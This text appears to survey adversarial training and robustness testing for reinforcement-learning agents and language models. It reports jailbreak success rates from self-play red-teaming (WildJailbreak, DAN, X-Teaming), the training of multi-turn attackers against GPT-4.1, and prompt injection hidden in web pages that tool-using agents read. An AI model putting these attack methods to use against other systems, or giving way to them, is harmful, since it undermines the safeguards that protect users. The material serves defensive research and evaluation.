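Self-RedTeam's comparison covers five models. The table compares victims trained on fixed prompts with victims trained by self-play. Both groups also had the supervised training.

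| Model | WildJailbreak attacks: fixed prompts | Self-play | DAN attacks: fixed prompts | Self-play | Benign prompts answered: fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
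| Llama with its refusals removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 45.2% | 39.6% | 89.4% | 80.6% |

Self-play reduced attack success on WildJailbreak for every model, but on DAN it helped only the last model. WildJailbreak also supplied the training seeds, so the gains are clearest on prompts related to those used in training. Every self-play victim answered fewer benign prompts, though often only slightly fewer. AlpacaEval scores were higher with self-play for two models and lower for three. The self-play runs added attacks to the fixed prompts, which gave them 50% more training samples, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

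The opposite experiment freezes the victim and trains only the attacker. In Liu and colleagues' version, the attacker could keep winning with one tactic, so it soon settled on that tactic and used it in 86% of its attacks. When the victim was learning too, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were 18% more diverse in meaning.

But attackers can settle on a few approaches even when the victim is learning too, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers did. Rewarding them for less predictable wording barely helped, because the same approach can be worded in many ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this lack of variety explains their victims' weakness on DAN, and they suggest rewarding new strategies instead. They didn't train a victim against a frozen attacker.

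### Conversations and agents

In a longer conversation, the state is everything the two models have said so far, so each message changes it. An attacker can ask for something in harmless-looking pieces, or change its approach after a refusal. The victim's answer affects what happens next, so the victim can no longer treat each message as a separate problem.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five turns. Their 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 80% of HarmBench requests with one message and on 91% with several. An attacker from an earlier system, SEMA, which writes all its messages before seeing any of the victim's replies, reached 85%.

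Each attacker message receives the success score of the reply it provokes, regardless of what happens later in the conversation. This is like setting the discount factor to 0, so a message that only sets up a later one gets nothing from this score. The second score partly makes up for this, because GPT-4.1 rates the attacker's messages as a series, including how well they build on one another.

These experiments didn't train the victim. The victims in Bullwinkel and colleagues' safety results, like those in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, had trained only on single exchanges. Wen and colleagues describe MAGIC as a multi-turn method, but the training algorithm they give also uses only single exchanges.

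X-Teaming, an automated attacker that converses with its victim, succeeded on 95% of harmful requests against the original Qwen model, 90% against the Self-RedTeam victim and 85% against the MAGIC victim. These rates are high partly because X-Teaming had ten approaches to each request and needed only one to work. Its success rate per attempt was 51% against the original model, 50% against Self-RedTeam and 43% against MAGIC, so resistance to single prompts carried over only weakly to conversations.

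Agents that use tools have the most complex state, since it also includes the files, web pages and accounts that their actions can change. Even an attacker that cannot talk to the agent can hide instructions in a page the agent will read, which researchers call prompt injection. The attack budget is then the text that the attacker can alter. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains against such attacks with a population of opponents. Another 2025 system, AdvEvo-MARL, applies joint training to groups of cooperating agents. According to Wen and colleagues, it focuses more on how safety depends on the connections between the agents than on making each model robust by itself.

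## Testing the trained victim and counting the cost

A training curve plots the victim's return against the attacker it is training with, so it is weak evidence of how the victim would do against any other attacker. In the guard game, the curve can reach 10 because the victim always goes right while the guard is stuck watching left, but that victim's worst-case return is 0. Even a curve that settles at 0.91, the value of the game, doesn't show how the victim would do against a different guard, because every victim averages 0.91 against a guard whose mix gives both routes the same expected return.

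### The fresh-attacker test

A better test has four steps:

1. Freeze the victim exactly as it will run after release, including its memory and its rule for picking actions.
2. Train new attackers against it from scratch, with the same attack budget and at least as much training as the attacker it trained with.
3. Use several kinds of attacker, and train each kind from several random starting points and with several settings.
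4. Report the victim's return against the most damaging attacker, and how many attackers were tried.

The amount of attacker training matters because a weak attacker makes any victim look robust. In Laser Tag, for example, population-trained victims resisted attackers at first but lost on average to attackers that kept training.

If the new attackers are $\pi_\alpha^1,\dots,\pi_\alpha^m$, the test gives

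$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu)\ \ge\ -\min_{i\le m}V^{\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha^i}$$

This is only a lower bound on exploitability, because the true worst case covers every permitted attacker and the test covers $m$ of them. The test can therefore show that a victim is fragile but can't prove that it is robust.

Sampling error can also make a victim look worse than it is. In one test on the Hopper robot, the victim's score had a standard deviation of 802 over 50 episodes, so its average was uncertain by about 113. If a developer tried 50 equally strong attackers and kept the lowest average, chance alone would make it about 250 too low. Retesting the victim against the chosen attacker in new episodes removes this bias.

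In small games such as Kuhn poker, a program can compute exploitability exactly by searching the whole game tree. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaced the full search with an attacker that learns and looks ahead. In small games, the attacker's results converged to the exact exploitability. In large games, where no exact figure is available, the attacker learned to exploit even an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method for board games.

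Certification proves that certain attacks must fail. Zhang and colleagues trained a victim to play the Atari game BankHeist and proved that, in more than 98% of states, no change of up to 1/255 in the brightness of each pixel would alter its action. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, tried six kinds of disturbance against this victim, and none noticeably lowered its score. However, this kind of certificate covers individual actions and doesn't guarantee the victim's return. In a game where one bad step is fatal, an attacker could still defeat the victim by exploiting the uncertified states.

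### When the attacker fails to learn

Sun and colleagues also showed that a test can easily miss a serious weakness. They compared their attack, PA-AD, with the one Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, which later papers call SA-RL. An SA-RL attacker has to learn a separate change for every number in the victim's observation. This is hard when the victim is a robot that observes 111 numbers, and harder when the victim plays a game from images.

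PA-AD divides the work in two. A neural network called the director learns which action $\hat a$ it would like the victim to take. A second component, the actor, then uses the victim's own network to find the permitted false state that brings the victim closest to that action:

$$\hat s=\arg\min_{s'\in B(s)}\ \lVert \pi_\nu(s')-\hat a\rVert$$

The director therefore only has to learn in the action space, which is usually much smaller. But unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs access to the victim's network.

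In the Atari game Pong, an undefended victim scored 21, the highest possible. With a tiny attack budget and equal training, the SA-RL attack reduced this to 20, while the PA-AD attack reduced it to −21, the lowest possible. A developer who tried only SA-RL would have concluded the victim was almost perfectly robust.

An attacker's success also depends on the settings of its learning algorithm. Sun and colleagues trained attackers with 216 combinations of settings against an undefended Walker2d robot, which scored 4,472 when undisturbed. Only one combination let SA-RL reduce the score to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. About a fifth of PA-AD's combinations brought it below 2,000. A developer who tried 50 random SA-RL combinations would have had a 23% chance of finding the successful one, while ten random PA-AD combinations would have given about a 90% chance of finding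 one that worked.

### Stronger attacks on the same victims

PA-AD overturned some results of ATLA, the alternating training method from Zhang and colleagues. The table gives scores for the most robust version of ATLA, which had memory and a smoothing penalty.

| Robot | No attack | Worst result in 2021 tests | Under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d | 3,842 | 3,239 | 1,224 |
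| HalfCheetah | 6,157 | 4,806 | 2,576 |
| Ant | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |

Zhang and colleagues had tested their victims against many newly trained attackers, but on Ant they had missed an attack that removed almost the whole score. The new attack also changed how the training methods compare. On HalfCheetah, it reduced ATLA's lead over smoothing alone from 1,778 points to 64.

Sun and colleagues then trained victims in alternation with PA-AD attackers. On Hopper, the victim scored 2,521 against a new PA-AD attacker but only 1,529 against SA-RL, an older and usually weaker attack. Testing it only against PA-AD, the kind of attacker used in training, would have overstated its worst-case score by about two thirds. These victims still did better than ATLA's on all four robots when each was judged by its score under the worst attack tried.

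Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, improved attackers that cannot look inside the victim. Such attackers usually explore by adding random noise to their actions, so they may never stumble on a subtle weakness. The new method, IMAP, adds a bonus for exploration to the attacker's objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\ -\Pr(\text{victim succeeds})+\tau J_I(\pi_\alpha)$$

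Here $\tau$ is the weight of the bonus $J_I$, which comes in four versions. They reward the attacker for visiting many different states, for leaving the regions it has already explored, for luring the victim into dangerous states, or for behaving differently from its own past policies. The bonus can interfere with the attacker's main objective, so Zheng and colleagues also developed a way to reduce $\tau$ during training.

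On four simulated robots, the best version of IMAP did more damage than SA-RL to 15 of the 22 victims, but no single version was best against every victim. The version with a bonus for dangerous states reduced the ATLA victim's score on Ant to 2,611, while SA-RL and the other three versions left it above 3,100. On Walker2d, the same version was the least effective of the four against the ATLA victim.

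In the headline result, IMAP reduced the scores of victims trained with WocaR, a method that estimates the worst-case return without training an attacker, by 34% to 54% compared with no attack. SA-RL had already caused most of this drop, and IMAP's best version lowered the scores by only a further 5% to 12%.

In You Shall Not Pass, IMAP won 84% of games, while Gleave and colleagues' method won 60% in the same experiment. IMAP's blocker learned to intercept the runner instead of collapsing on the ground. Gleave and colleagues' own best attacker had won 86%, so IMAP's advantage may be that it finds a strong attack more reliably.

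IMAP's results also show why testers should state what the attacker had access to. The ATLA victim on Ant scored 2,611 points against IMAP but 220 against PA-AD, which could use the victim's network. The two attackers also had different rewards, which may explain part of the gap. A developer always has access to the victim's network and can use it for testing, even if real attackers will not have that access.

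### What each kind of training costs

Training against a fixed attacker requires solving one learning problem, plus training the attacker once if it isn't a script. Alternating training requires solving about two, because each agent needs its own episodes. Simultaneous updates need somewhat fewer episodes than alternating training but still update two networks. Using two learning rates doesn't change the compute per update, but the victim may need more updates because it learns slowly.

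Training a full best response before every victim step takes far more computation, which Liu and colleagues give as a reason for preferring two learning rates. Sun and colleagues needed 1.46 hours on one graphics processor to train a PA-AD attacker against Walker2d. A typical victim for this robot makes about 2,400 updates, so training a new attacker before each one would take nearly 150 days. Starting each attacker from the previous one would save much of this time, since the victim barely changes between updates.

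If each of $n$ opponents trains as much as the victim, the total amount of training is $n+1$ times that of training the victim alone. The total doesn't grow with $n$ if the opponents share a fixed amount of training, as Vinitsky and colleagues' attackers do.

A thorough test can require much more computation than any of these differences. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained 108 attackers for each training method and reported the strongest. On Ant, each attacker trained for 10 million steps, or 1.08 billion in total, while the victim's own training took about 15 million. Using a fixed attacker to halve the training computation therefore saves little if the victim will be tested this way.

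### Losing return when nobody attacks

Victims trained for the worst case can do worse when the attacker is weak or absent. The table shows scores without an attack from tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues.

| Robot | No defence | Smoothing only | ATLA with memory and smoothing | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 3,705 | 3,291 | 3,616 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 4,487 | 3,842 | 4,156 |
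| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 3,632 | 6,157 | 6,032 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 4,292 | 5,359 | 5,596 |

In undisturbed play on HalfCheetah, the defended victims scored between 13% and 49% lower than the undefended one, but on Hopper all three scored higher. No robust victim can beat the best policy for undisturbed play, so ordinary training had not found that policy on Hopper. Robust training sometimes improves a poorly trained victim, and this improvement can hide how much caution lowers the score.

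The conflict exists in the guard game because the equilibrium victim gains nothing from a guard's habit. A victim that plays many episodes could learn the habit after release.

### Keeping several policies

Liu and colleagues' method, PROTECTED, stores several victim policies and learns which to use. It measures success by regret, which compares the victim's total return over $T$ episodes with that of the best single policy in hindsight:

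$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V^{\pi,\pi_\alpha^t}-V^{\pi_\nu^t,\pi_\alpha^t}\Big)$$

where $\pi_\nu^t$ and $\pi_\alpha^t$ are the policies in episode $t$. Low regret means that the victim does well against weak attackers as well as strong ones.

Competing with every possible policy is too hard for the victim. Suppose an attacker always shows the victim the same meaningless observation, and only one sequence of left and right moves earns a reward. Over 20 steps there are about a million sequences, and the victim can do little except try them. The victim therefore competes only with a short list of $K$ stored policies.

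A policy belongs on the list if it is non-dominated, meaning that no random mixture of the other policies does at least as well against every attacker. In the guard game, "always left", "always right" and the equal mix all qualify. Each fixed route is the best response to one guard, and the equal mix guarantees more than choosing a fixed route at random for the whole episode.

To find such policies, PROTECTED trains each new victim together with an attacker. The attacker is trained to maximise the new victim's lead over the best stored policy, rather than to minimise the new victim's return, so it searches for situations that the stored policies handle badly.

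After release, the program draws one policy for each episode and updates its weight with a standard algorithm called EXP3:

$$w(\pi)\ \leftarrow\ w(\pi)\,\exp\!\big(\eta R/w(\pi)\big)$$

where $R$ is the episode's return and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. The program then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Dividing by $w(\pi)$ compensates for policies that it rarely tries. For episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret relative to the stored policies is at most

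$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}$$

With five policies and 800 episodes, this is 20% of the highest possible return. To guarantee 1%, the victim would need about 320,000 episodes, though in Liu and colleagues' experiments it identified the best policy within 800. That many episodes may be acceptable for a game-playing program, but not for a drone, which could fail hundreds of times before it identifies its attacker. The victim also has to observe its own return, which may be difficult outside a simulator.

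The table compares PROTECTED, with five stored policies, to WocaR. "Worst" is the lowest score under four kinds of disturbance, including SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Robot | WocaR, no attack | WocaR, worst | PROTECTED, no attack | PROTECTED, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 2,390 | 3,652 | 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 2,722 | 6,319 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,269 | 7,095 | 4,411 |
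| Ant | 5,596 | 3,164 | 5,769 | 4,312 |

PROTECTED did better in every column, and on HalfCheetah it recovered almost all of the undefended victim's score. The figures of 5,803 and 4,312 are uncertain, because an appendix gives 4,239 and 4,273 for the same results. Those two numbers also appear as results for WocaR, so the appendix figures may be copying errors.

Adaptation explains only part of the improvement. Liu and colleagues also applied EXP3 to a list of three existing victims, trained with ATLA, PA-AD and WocaR. Under the PA-AD attack, this list scored 3,158 on Walker2d, compared with 5,803 for PROTECTED, so the new policies mattered more than switching between them. The new policies may also have benefited from extra training, since each one starts from the previous policy. By the fifth policy, the Walker2d victim has trained for 7.5 million steps, compared with 5 million for Sun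 and colleagues' victims.

All these scores are medians over 21 trained victims. The best of WocaR's 21 Hopper victims scored 3,284 under PA-AD, more than the best PROTECTED victim's 3,057. Liu and colleagues suggest that the older methods often get stuck at local optima, while PROTECTED finds good policies more reliably. PROTECTED took about twice as long to train as the methods they compared it with. Three stored policies were enough to beat those methods, but in theory some games need a list of policies that doubles in length with every extra step.

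### Exploiting a victim that adapts

An attacker can try to exploit the victim's adaptation. Suppose a guard watches left for 100 episodes and then right for the next 100. The adaptive victim learns to go right and earns about 10 per episode, then earns almost nothing until it changes routes. Even if it never changes, it averages about 5, so the guard gives up a lot to do this. But the guard has chosen which episodes the victim loses, which helps the guard if the first 100 were practice games and the next one decides a tournament. Regret counts all episodes equally, so a victim with low average regret can still lose the episodes that matter most.

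Liu and colleagues acknowledge that attacking an adaptive victim is harder to analyse, because the victim is no longer a fixed part of the attacker's environment. They propose an attacker that expects the victim to find its best stored policy:

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha}\ \max_{\pi_\nu\in\tilde\Pi}\ V^{\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha}$$

where $\tilde\Pi$ is the list. This attacker still commits to one policy, so it can't lure the victim into a habit and then change tactics. In their other tests, PA-AD attacks switched on and off, either at regular intervals or at random. PROTECTED earned more on average than the victims it was compared with, but these attacks didn't respond to its current weights. A fair test of an adaptive victim would freeze its learning rule instead of its policy, and train attackers over many episodes to exploit that rule.

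### Comparing the training methods

The table lists the main methods for training a single victim policy. The listed guarantees apply to finite games, and the listed costs exclude the final test.

| Training | Guarantee | Compute | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacker | Best response to that attacker only | One learning problem, plus the attacker's training if needed | A new attacker finds another weakness, as happened after fine-tuning |
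| Alternating | None in general | About two learning problems | The agents cycle, or one overpowers the other |
| Timescale-separated, full best responses | Near-lowest exploitability, averaged over training, if starting states give good coverage | A full attacker run for every victim step | Too slow for large games, where the attacker may also miss the best response |
| Timescale-separated, two learning rates | Same, if the learning rates suit the game | About two learning problems, possibly with more updates | The attacker lags behind if the ratio is too small, though the method did well in RoboSumo |
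| Population of $n$ attackers | None for a fixed population; PSRO reaches an equilibrium if it keeps adding exact best responses | $n+1$ learning problems if every attacker trains as long as the victim | The attackers share one strategy, and a new attacker uses another |
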